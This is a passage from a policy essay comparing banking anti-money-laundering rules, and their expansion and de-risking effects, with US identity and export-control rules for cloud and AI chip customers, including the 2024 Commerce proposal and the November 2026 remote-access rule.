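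FATF recognized the danger to its reputation, and its president at the time spoke out strongly against de-risking. But it could not order banks to keep accounts that lost them money. If a regulator punishes banks for serving the wrong customers but never for refusing the right ones, banks will refuse too many. This is the same incentive problem Takáts described, but a needless closure takes away Dana's account, whereas a needless report takes away only some of her privacy.

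### Political fights over closed accounts

A bank that closes an account usually doesn't have to give a reason, and if it has filed a SAR, it isn't allowed to say so. Customers have to guess, and some conclude that the bank closed their account because of their politics. They may be right, but the secrecy makes this hard to prove or disprove. It also lets banks cite their "risk appetite" when they would rather not explain a decision.

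American conservatives made this complaint for years. They pointed to Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department program that began in 2013 and pressured banks over payday lenders and other lawful but unpopular businesses. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order required bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, because the term was vague enough for examiners to use against any controversial customer. It also required them to look for banks that had refused or closed accounts because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful businesses, and to penalize those banks where appropriate.

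The order addressed a real problem, since a bank should judge a gun shop or a socialist magazine by its transactions. For the first time, banks faced a serious threat of punishment for closing too many accounts as well as too few. But the order left most of the incentives behind de-risking in place. A bank still faces a large penalty if it misses a launderer, and it still earns very little from a money-transfer shop. It can still close the shop's account on the grounds of cost rather than politics.

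The administration also departed within months from the order's principle that banks should judge customers individually and by objective risk. The September 2025 memorandum on political violence, which refers to "anti-capitalism", and the May 2026 immigration order both fell short of that standard. Banks now risk trouble for closing accounts over politics and for overlooking customers whom the government has described partly in political terms.

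### Did growth run only one way?

If the rules could only grow, the cutbacks of 2025 and 2026 should not have happened. American officials made several, some of them large, while expanding the regime elsewhere:

| Direction | Expansion | Cutback |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Immigration status and the funding of political violence | No clear example |
| Businesses | Stablecoin issuers | Duties for investment advisers postponed to 2028 |
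| People and information | Reports on smaller cash transactions near the border | American companies exempted from the ownership registry; plans for private wallets and small foreign transfers withdrawn |
| Agencies and uses | Banks may share data about suspected fraud | No clear example, apart from the planned deletion of registry records |
| Penalties | More than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | Proposed limits on enforcement against banks |

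Coverage of businesses, information requirements and penalties therefore shrank at times as well as grew, but growth was much closer to one-way for the purposes of the rules and access to the reports. None of these cutbacks stopped an agency from searching SARs or removed a purpose that officials had added earlier.

This pattern fits the explanation about hidden costs. Small companies, banks, investment advisers and the cryptocurrency industry could see what the rules cost them, and they had trade associations or lawyers to object. Customers benefited when an organized business shared their interests, as happened with private-wallet users. No business had a similar reason to oppose wider access to the database, because banks pay to file reports but are little affected by how many officials later read them.

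A simpler explanation for the pattern is that this administration wanted less regulation of business and more immigration enforcement, and changed the rules to suit both aims. Two years under one president is too little evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

Halliday, Levi and Reuter expected the international system to last, but thought that if it ever collapsed, the United States would probably be the cause, either by losing interest or by pushing its own foreign policy too hard. The American cutbacks are a mild example of losing interest. They came from a government that wanted lighter duties for business, not from new evidence that the rules fail to reduce crime, since nobody had collected any. A government with other priorities could therefore reverse them without new evidence too.

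## What identity rules for cloud customers exist or are proposed?

The US government has tried to regulate cloud customers under two bodies of law, emergency powers and export controls. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used emergency powers to propose detailed rules that would have given cloud companies duties much like a bank's, but it does not appear to have made them final. An export control rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips that will serve large rentals to Chinese companies, so data centers have to find out which of their customers are Chinese.

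The stated target changed along the way:

| Date | Measure | Stated target | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive Order 13984 | Foreign hackers on American servers | Still needs a regulation to take effect |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Foreigners training large AI models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2024 | Commerce Department proposal | Both of the above | Apparently never final |
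| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of controlled chips over a network | Passed the House; the Senate had not voted by late July |
| January 2026 | Rule on chip sales to China | Banned users reaching exported chips remotely | Adopted |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Chinese and some other companies renting chips abroad | In force |

### Hackers who rent servers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. The order concerned hacking and did not mention AI. Foreign hackers can rent a server from an American company, attack from it, and then move to another and destroy the evidence before investigators can serve legal papers on the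 first company.

Trump issued the order without a vote in Congress. He relied on the 1977 emergency powers law, which the Treasury later used against Tornado Cash, and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. Commerce asked for preliminary comments that September but took three years to publish a proposal.

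### A much narrower idea for AI

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed identity checks for a different purpose, to let the government see who was developing the most capable AI models. The checks would apply only to customers renting enough computing power to build such a model, and other customers would notice no change. Government and industry would set the computing threshold together and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

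Identity checks meant to catch hackers have to cover nearly every cloud account, because a hacker can work from a server that costs a few dollars a month. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so checks on AI developers can exempt almost all customers, and the case for AI oversight therefore doesn't justify identifying small ones.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, told Commerce to make IaaS providers report any foreigner who used their services to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in ...". Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, this meant only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster of machines.

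The phrase about malicious activity connected AI training to the hacking emergency, under which Biden could act without Congress. The 2021 order was meant to help investigators identify who had rented a server after someone used it in an attack. The 2023 order had a broader purpose, because the government would also learn what law-abiding foreign customers were building.

### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

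Commerce published a single proposal for both purposes on January 29, 2024. Its core was a customer identification program (CIP), the same term that banks use. Each provider would have had to:

1. find out whether a customer, and each of the customer's beneficial owners, was American or foreign
2. collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and payment details, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account
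3. verify the foreign customer's identity, and have a written procedure for cases where it could not
4. keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it
5. certify its program to Commerce every year

The proposal defined beneficial owners much as FinCEN's rule for banks does, with the same 25% threshold.

Under the proposal, a provider would not have had to collect the full set of details about an American caterer renting a small server for her booking page. But it would have had to ask where she and any co-owners were from, because it would have needed to check every customer to identify the foreign ones. The proposal set no minimum account size. It also covered free trials, which makes sense for catching hackers, since a free server is as useful to them as a paid one. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have needed identity programs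 too.

Under a separate reporting duty, a provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about a foreign customer's large AI training run, including who the customer was and roughly how much computation the run would use. Commerce would have set the size of run that triggered a report later, in "interpretive rules", which agencies can generally issue without asking for public comment. A later official could have lowered the threshold in the same way. FinCEN used a similar kind of document in 2013 to bring cryptocurrency exchanges under its rules.

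Commerce could also have used "special measures", an idea from section 311 of the Patriot Act, to forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or for a whole country.

Under the proposal, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran what Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a set of security practices for detecting and stopping misuse. This may have been the better approach to hacking, because a hacker can buy a stolen identity but still has to carry out the attack from the server. Exempt providers would have known less about who their customers were, but customers would still have lost privacy because the providers would have monitored their machines more closely.

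Providers objected to the plan's cost and scope. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the AI reports, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. His own 2021 order on hackers stayed in place, so Commerce could still finish the identity rules.

### Renting a chip was not exporting it

Officials were more worried about China. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

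BIS itself had made this possible. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position fits the wording of the law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). When someone in Beijing uses a chip that stays in a Malaysian data center, none of these takes place. Data center companies in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses renting chips to such customers.

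*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese companies might rent computing power equal to 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would increase China's total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%.

The chip rules already had a test for deciding which companies counted as Chinese. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, an earlier rule required a license for exports to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, include China. Without the parent test, a Chinese firm could buy through a subsidiary in Singapore.

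The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, moved the parent test to another part of the regulations. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, exporters wondered whether the parent test had gone too. A year later BIS told them that the test still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added that genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

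*Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that Nvidia was selling advanced chips to two companies in California with links to Chinese parents. One of them had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. Both could easily have passed a check of names and addresses. The parent test would not necessarily have stopped the sales either, because it applies to destinations outside the United States.

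BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users. The company applying for the license must also give the government a list of remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The government therefore receives some customers' names before the chips ship, whereas the 2024 Commerce proposal would mostly have left names with the provider.

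### What Congress might add

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over the rental itself. The House passed it with bipartisan support in January 2026. As of July 30, a companion bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, either by itself or as part of the annual defense bill. An earlier version stalled in the Senate after September 2024.

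The House text defines remote access as a foreigner's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is located. The bill leaves BIS to decide which items, countries and uses to restrict. It does not itself order providers to identify anyone, but it covers people who were negligent about whether remote access was taking place. Any restriction based on nationality would also give a provider good reason to ask its customers where they were from.

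The House and Senate texts differ most on how much of the cloud they cover:

| Kind of service | What the customer gets | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Rented machines | Yes | Yes |
| Platform as a service | A managed system for building or training software | Apparently | No |
| Software as a service | A finished program, such as a chatbot | Apparently | No |

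The Senate text also names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries it concerns. IAPS thinks the text is too narrow, because a company that can't rent the machines could train the same model on a managed platform. Adding managed platforms would close this gap without covering every website.

Covering finished software would be a much bigger step because it could give BIS power over who may use an American AI model, as well as who may rent the chips to train one. The Commerce Secretary has already tried something close to this, sending the AI company Anthropic a letter that required a license before it released its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access. IAPS points out that the letter relied on rules about military and intelligence users, and that it is unclear whether those rules cover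 someone who uses a model through a website. It suggests that Congress could write clear limits on such controls instead of leaving officials to stretch other powers. That is a good argument for debating the power openly, although granting the power broadly could also make such restrictions more common.

### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for the Senate, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated the export of chips, which avoided the question of whether renting them out counts as exporting. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide each application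 individually. The limit is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed.

Suppose a data center company in Osaka buys 5,000 chips and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a startup in Singapore. The startup has a Singaporean director and pays from a local bank account, but a company in Shenzhen owns it through two holding companies. The rule would work roughly as follows:

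1. The chip seller has to look into whom the Osaka company will serve. If it knows about the startup's rental and parent, it needs a license before it ships.
2. The Osaka company has to trace the startup's owners up to Shenzhen, because a local address proves nothing about the ultimate parent.
3. If the Osaka company takes on the startup only after the chips have arrived, it needs a license itself, even if someone else originally exported them.
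4. If it was already renting to the startup before November 19, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent far more than the limit to run its recommendations. But the Osaka company can use this exemption only if it knows what the customer is doing with the chips. Banks similarly have to find out what an account is for.

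The identity duty is broad and vague. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule's summary does not specify which details to collect, so companies must work out how to do these checks.

Companies can't protect themselves by not asking who owns their customers. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A cautious data center operator will therefore probably demand ownership documents from every large customer, including those with no connection to China.

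A data center may also have to identify the parent companies of small customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the limit as an aggregate and advises operators to consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's. If the limit applies to all Chinese customers together, 20 Chinese companies renting 40 H100 chips each would exceed it, and the data center would need to know each one's parent. Wiley instead describes computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

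### Rules that follow the chip

Neither the Osaka company nor its customer has an American owner. American law applies to them because the United States claims authority over the chips wherever they go. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule sets no minimum share of American content, so a covered chip remains subject to it even after someone builds the chip into a foreign-made machine.

Like FATCA, the rule relies on companies abroad needing something from the United States, in this case Nvidia's chips. The pressure to comply may be stronger than under FATCA, because data centers have few alternatives to those chips.

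The rule also puts pressure on governments. It requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely places for smuggling. Exports are exempt if the buyer has an American parent and the exporter files reports. BIS will monitor whether other countries tolerate evasion, and might respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. FATF uses its grey list for much the same purpose, but its members agree on the listings, while the US government makes these decisions alone.

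The restrictions apply to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so they do not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia without anyone needing a license under this rule, though other restrictions might apply. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company.

### Who wrote it, and who voted

In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said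 he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The Treasury also oversees FinCEN and the sanctions office, so it has decades of experience making private businesses check their customers. That might explain the rule's emphasis on ownership. But the press release gave no reason for the Treasury's role and did not suggest that FinCEN will receive data from cloud companies.

The rule is hard to classify as either a chosen expansion or unvoted reuse. Congress approved its purpose, keeping advanced American technology from strengthening foreign militaries, in the 2018 export law. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it is odd to forbid selling a chip to a company that can legally rent it. But BIS had held for 17 years that the law didn't cover renting, and the House had passed a bill to change that. BIS issued the rule while the bill was still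 waiting in the Senate, and the rule took effect before the public could comment.

Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal. A data center would have a strong complaint if BIS punished it for relying on the old opinions. If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, it will approve controls that officials have already introduced, as it did in 1970 with the Treasury's wartime cash reports.

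### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. This puts chips on a common scale, because most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

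Nobody can run that many chips at full speed for long, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose they reach 40% of their maximum speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, and work for 90 days:

1. At full speed, 760 chips perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second.
2. At 40%, they perform about 3 × 10^17.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

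The threshold in Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 operations, is about 43 times as high. These 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach it. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double their speed and cut the time to about five years.

A run of 2.3 × 10^24 operations would still produce a substantial model. That is about seven times the estimated training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and perhaps a tenth of GPT-4's. It would cost about $3.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The limit is far above anything Dana would rent for her business, but a university group or a well-funded startup could reach it.

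The two thresholds measure different things, so the comparison is only rough. The 2023 figure counts the computation in one training run, which a provider may not know until the run is well under way. TPP measures how much hardware the customer can use at once, which the data center can read from the contract. TPP also includes chips that run finished models for users, so a company could exceed the limit without training anything.

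The limit is low compared with the trade it is meant to control. Chinese companies reportedly could rent 670,000 H100 equivalents, about 880 times the limit. A low limit makes evasion harder because a customer would have to split a large order among hundreds of data centers. The rule also counts "linked" data centers, those that operate as a unified whole, as one. But a company that wants only 1,500 chips could try renting 750 from each of two unconnected operators, much as a depositor might split $19,000 between two banks.

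As chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach 12,000,000. If BIS doesn't change the limit, more customers will exceed it as ordinary projects use more computing power, just as inflation brought cash deposits with less buying power over the $10,000 threshold.

### AI companies' own checks

Some AI companies check customers even though no specific law requires it. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some business customers for a government identity document before they could use its most advanced models through its developer service. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's ownership test resembles the one in the chip rules, but it applies to those who use a finished model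 rather than those who rent the hardware. A company can change such a policy at any time, and a customer it turns away can do little except use another model.

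## Does the comparison between banks and cloud providers hold?

Supporters of compute KYC openly model it on banking, while several organizations that commented on the 2024 Commerce Department proposal thought banking was the wrong model. They argued mostly about whether identity rules would work for cloud companies and what they would cost. Whether the rules would expand, as the banks' rules did, is a separate question. Some differences between banks and cloud companies make the rules less useful for cloud companies but more likely to expand.

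### What supporters take from banking

Egan and Heim draw practical lessons from the banks. Regulators should impose serious penalties early, so that providers don't ignore the rules as banks did at first. Regulators should also expect customers to split large computing jobs into smaller ones, as depositors split cash. Governments should eventually set up an international body like FATF, or customers will move to countries with weaker rules. The rules should apply only above a high threshold, about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, partly because banks' checks are so expensive.

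These lessons are about making the rules effective. Their account of banking leaves out how the records came to be used for new purposes, how many officials can search them without a warrant, and how the cost of checking led banks to drop whole classes of customers. They also expected the new American registry of company owners to make it harder to hide behind shell companies, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it, which removes most of that safeguard.

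Even their plan might have reached beyond the largest customers. They suggested combining it with President Trump's 2021 order on hackers, so that every infrastructure as a service (IaaS) customer would go through a light identity check and only the largest would face a full one.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites AML rules as one of several precedents, along with airlines' duty to identify passengers. Under its proposals, cloud providers would first keep records, then verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The checks would also extend from foreign customers to Americans training the most advanced models. If Congress voted for all this, the expansion would be deliberate, but the paper shows that some supporters saw the 2024 proposal's focus on foreigners as a first step.

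*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt the training of dangerous models. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The paper describes compute KYC as "a natural extension of its success in finance" but gives little evidence of that success. Finance is not among the four historical precedents it examines in detail, which include the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Its main banking example is the $1.3 billion penalty that FinCEN imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to run its checks properly. The penalty shows that regulators can punish a bank, but also that a large bank was still failing 54 years after the Bank Secrecy Act.

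### Costs, standards and stolen identities

The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies, told the Commerce Department not to compare cloud providers with banks. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, argued that banks can check customers because governments have agreed on worldwide standards for doing so, whereas foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identities. This is a weak reason to reject the comparison, because American banks had no worldwide standards either when Congress gave them these duties in 1970, and FATF was not founded until 1989.

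The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, objected to the cost. Commerce had assumed that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review. But most of those banks handled 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 people working on them, so each person handled at most about eight a month. The survey therefore probably measured reviews of complicated corporate clients. It is little help in estimating the cost of checking Dana, though it may be more useful for a company that rents thousands of chips and has owners in several countries.

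A stronger objection is that hackers would lie about who they are. The coalition relied on a 2023 report by the president's telecommunications security committee, a panel of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce hackers' abuse of American servers and would expand the market for stolen identities. IST, a security think tank that had consulted people with experience of KYC at banks as well as cloud companies, also expected the checks to have limited value and thought sophisticated government hackers would find them "a mere inconvenience" (IST, 2024).

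This is good evidence against identity checks as a defense against hackers, who need only a cheap server for a short time. It is weaker evidence against checks on large AI customers, because Egan and Heim point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiating with a sales team, which a customer can't get through with a stolen credit card. So the checks are least likely to work against hackers, even though stopping hackers would require checking the most people.

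### A privacy law that banks' customers lacked

CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, campaigns against unwarranted government access to electronic communications. It supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the duty to report AI training would make many providers break the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Many IaaS providers fit that description.
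2. Such a company may not give the government a customer's name, address or payment details unless the government has a subpoena, court order or warrant. There are exceptions for consent and for emergencies that threaten life.
3. The proposal would have made providers send Commerce those details, without a subpoena, whenever they learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model.
4. Commerce was relying on the 1977 emergency powers law. That law is general, and it can't override a specific statute on customer records.

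For the last step, CDT cited *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024). Litt had been the top lawyer in the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, and Salgado had run law enforcement and information security at Google, so they had seen government requests for customer data from both sides. They add that Congress passed the privacy law later and could have made an exception for presidential emergencies, but did not. They also say the proposal did not mention the problem.

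Bank customers had no such law in 1970, and the one they got in 1978 doesn't cover the reports that banks must file. The 1986 Act has no matching exception. Officials who want routine reports on cloud customers would therefore probably need a vote in Congress, so requirements are less likely to grow without one than they were in banking.

The protection has gaps, however. It restricts what providers may tell the government but not what they must collect, and CDT accepted that the Act allowed the proposed record-keeping. Investigators could still get the records with a subpoena. The consent exception could become another gap. CDT thought the exception did not apply to the 2024 proposal, but a later rule could push providers to require every customer to consent to disclosure in advance, much as FATCA had foreign banks ask American customers for waivers.

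ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* warned that reporting customers' details might break the 1986 Act and would cause conflict with the European Union. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) overstates the legal problem by citing this comment as grounds for saying that cloud KYC was "deemed incompatible" with other rules, such as those on privacy. The comment is the opinion of one opponent, a think tank, and it does not make every form of identity check unlawful.

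### How many people the checks would reach

Nearly every adult has a bank account, but very few people will ever rent hundreds of AI chips. Identity checks limited to those few customers would collect far less information about ordinary people than banks do.

The 2024 proposal was not limited in that way. Commerce's low estimate was that it would cover 25 providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the definition of IaaS fit a census category with more than 17,000 companies, and feared that it could cover someone starting a blog or storing family photos online. The coalition had reason to emphasize the widest reading, but the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, had also argued for broad coverage in 2022, including web hosting and domain registration. The studios presumably wanted help finding people who pirate films, so even before Commerce published its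 draft, the rule had a potential use that had little to do with foreign hackers.

American customers would have had to prove that they were American. CDT noted that a driver's license doesn't prove this, because foreigners can get one. Dana might have had to send her web host a passport, and the host might have kept a copy to show auditors. CDT asked Commerce to make providers destroy such documents promptly after checking them.

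A rule for chip rentals could therefore reach fewer ordinary people than the banking rules, while a rule aimed at hackers could reach about as many. Commerce put both into one proposal, and the Chamber sensibly asked it to separate them. A narrow rule would also draw less public protest, though. The 1998 "Know Your Customer" proposal failed after hundreds of thousands of people objected, but few people would write to an agency about checks on companies that train AI.

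### Thresholds that drift in opposite directions

If officials leave the thresholds unchanged, inflation makes the banks' cash threshold stricter, but a threshold measured in training compute becomes weaker. As developers find more efficient methods, they need fewer operations to train a model of a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to two separate examples, a training run of 10^26 operations and one costing $50 million, which is Egan and Heim's figure for GPT-4. It assumes the price per operation stays the same.

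| Years later | Operations for the same ability | Cost for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $50 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $8.3 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $230,000 |

After three years, the roughly 760 H100 chips that reach the limit in the November 2026 export rule could do the first job in about 18 days. The sixfold rate is an average, and the computing power needed will fall faster for some abilities than for others.

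Recent models show the same problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The 2024 proposal would not have required reports on an American developer like Anthropic, but a foreign developer with equally efficient methods could also have stayed under a 10^26 threshold.

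Egan and Heim thought the threshold might have to fall, but could also rise if society became better at handling the risks. They defended a high threshold partly because anyone who could pay $50 million for a training run could afford the checks. But if officials kept lowering it to cover models of the same ability, after three years the checks would reach customers spending $230,000, such as university laboratories.

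Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without the full Parliament's approval. That makes technical sense, but it takes the decision away from elected legislators. Commerce similarly planned to set the threshold for AI reports later through "interpretive rules". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that those rules would create new legal duties, so the public had a right to comment on them first.

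The pressure to lower a compute threshold is therefore stronger than anything banks' customers faced, and it works much faster. But officials have to announce each cut, which gives opponents a chance to challenge it. Opponents don't get that chance with the export rule's limit on total processing performance (TPP), because it tightens by itself as chips get faster.

### What a provider can see

US officials had cited suspicious activity reports (SARs) as a model for reports from cloud companies. ITIF, which promotes technological innovation and worried about American cloud companies' sales abroad, called this "a bad, or at least incomplete, model". A bank can see who paid whom and how much, while a cloud company generally can't see what its customer is running. ITIF wrongly treated cash transactions above $10,000 as a reason to file a SAR, but its main point is sound.

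Providers know how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognize a large training run and estimate its size. This information would not reveal what data the customer used or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said its members could not tell whether a customer was training AI. Both may be right, since the researchers had giant data centers in mind and most of the coalition's members operate on a much smaller scale.

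If reports contain too little to be useful, officials will have a reason to ask for more. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes one possibility, automated monitoring that would inspect a customer's logs only after strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. It also points out that developers can improve a model's performance by using more computation when it runs, which would not appear in a record of training.

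That step may face stronger legal obstacles than bank reporting did. *Compute Monitoring*, a Note in a Harvard law journal, argues that customers who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even on a rented machine. It also argues that forcing providers to build a way around the encryption would violate the First Amendment, but it would allow reports of measurements such as the processing power a customer used. That distinction fits *United States v. Miller*, because usage totals are the provider's business records, much as the microfilmed checks were the bank's. It is less certain that courts would protect the encrypted contents. There is more pressure than in banking to collect new kinds of information, but customers also have a better legal argument against it.

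### Few providers, and customers who can leave

According to Allison and Triolo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, whereas FinCEN deals with hundreds of thousands of filers. With so few large providers, supervising most of the market would be cheap, and so would adding another duty later. The largest companies could also afford identity checks more easily than their smaller rivals. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million just to set up an identity program.

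So far, concentration has not led the industry to accept the rules. Allison and Triolo report that the first attempt to write them stalled early in the Biden administration after companies objected. Cloud companies also have a reason to resist that banks mostly lack, since a foreign government or business may not want to store its files with a company that reports to Washington. Allison and Triolo note that French AI experts had warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets. Officials would therefore probably find it harder to expand the use of cloud records than of bank reports.

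Customers can also leave a cloud provider more easily than a bank. Dana can move her booking page if a web host turns her away, but she will struggle to pay her staff or take card payments if her bank closes her account. Providers that ask too many questions will lose business, so they have a reason to oppose rules that require more. However, banks also complained in 1999 about losing business to unregulated competitors, and Congress later gave many of those competitors the same duties.

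A company that needs thousands of advanced chips has far fewer choices. The American export rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so a startup refused by a data center in Osaka may also be refused in Singapore. Refusal could hurt that startup as much as losing a bank account hurts Dana. IST and the Chamber asked for fair procedures for providers whose security programs Commerce found inadequate. Refused customers would also need a way to appeal. Because these customers can't easily switch providers, competition will do much less to stop the rules from growing for them than for ordinary web hosting customers.

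### What success would look like

Identity rules meant to stop hackers would be as hard to evaluate as AML rules. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that, three years after the 2021 order, there was still no reliable data on how often hackers used rented servers or how much damage this caused.

Large training runs are easier to count because providers bill for the chips. An auditor could list the large models that developers announce and check whether providers had reported the training runs behind them. If many were missing, the rule would be failing. The audit would miss secret models, and it would not show that the reports had prevented any harm. Still, if someone does the audit, Congress would have a better basis for ending a useless rule than it ever had for the banks' reports, so it should be easier to stop the rule from expanding without evidence that it works.

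The size of the possible harm has the opposite effect. Money laundering involves huge numbers of transactions, and missing one rarely matters much. Egan and Heim worry about AI that could help people without expertise make biological weapons, and Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about a permanent loss of human control. If they are right, failing to catch a single dangerous customer could be disastrous.

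Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $4,500 and has a 1% chance of stopping a dangerous customer from causing harm. If the harm would be $1 million, the check pays for itself only when there is at least a 45% chance that the customer is dangerous. If the harm would be $10 billion, a chance of about 1 in 22,000 is enough. At that level of harm, a careful government would check customers who are almost certainly harmless, and it could justify repeatedly lowering the threshold for checks.

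That is a serious argument for compute KYC, and it also makes expansion more likely than in banking. But the argument depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and it holds only if the customer could build something that dangerous. The $4,500 figure for the cost of a check also includes nothing for what officials might later do with the records of harmless customers.
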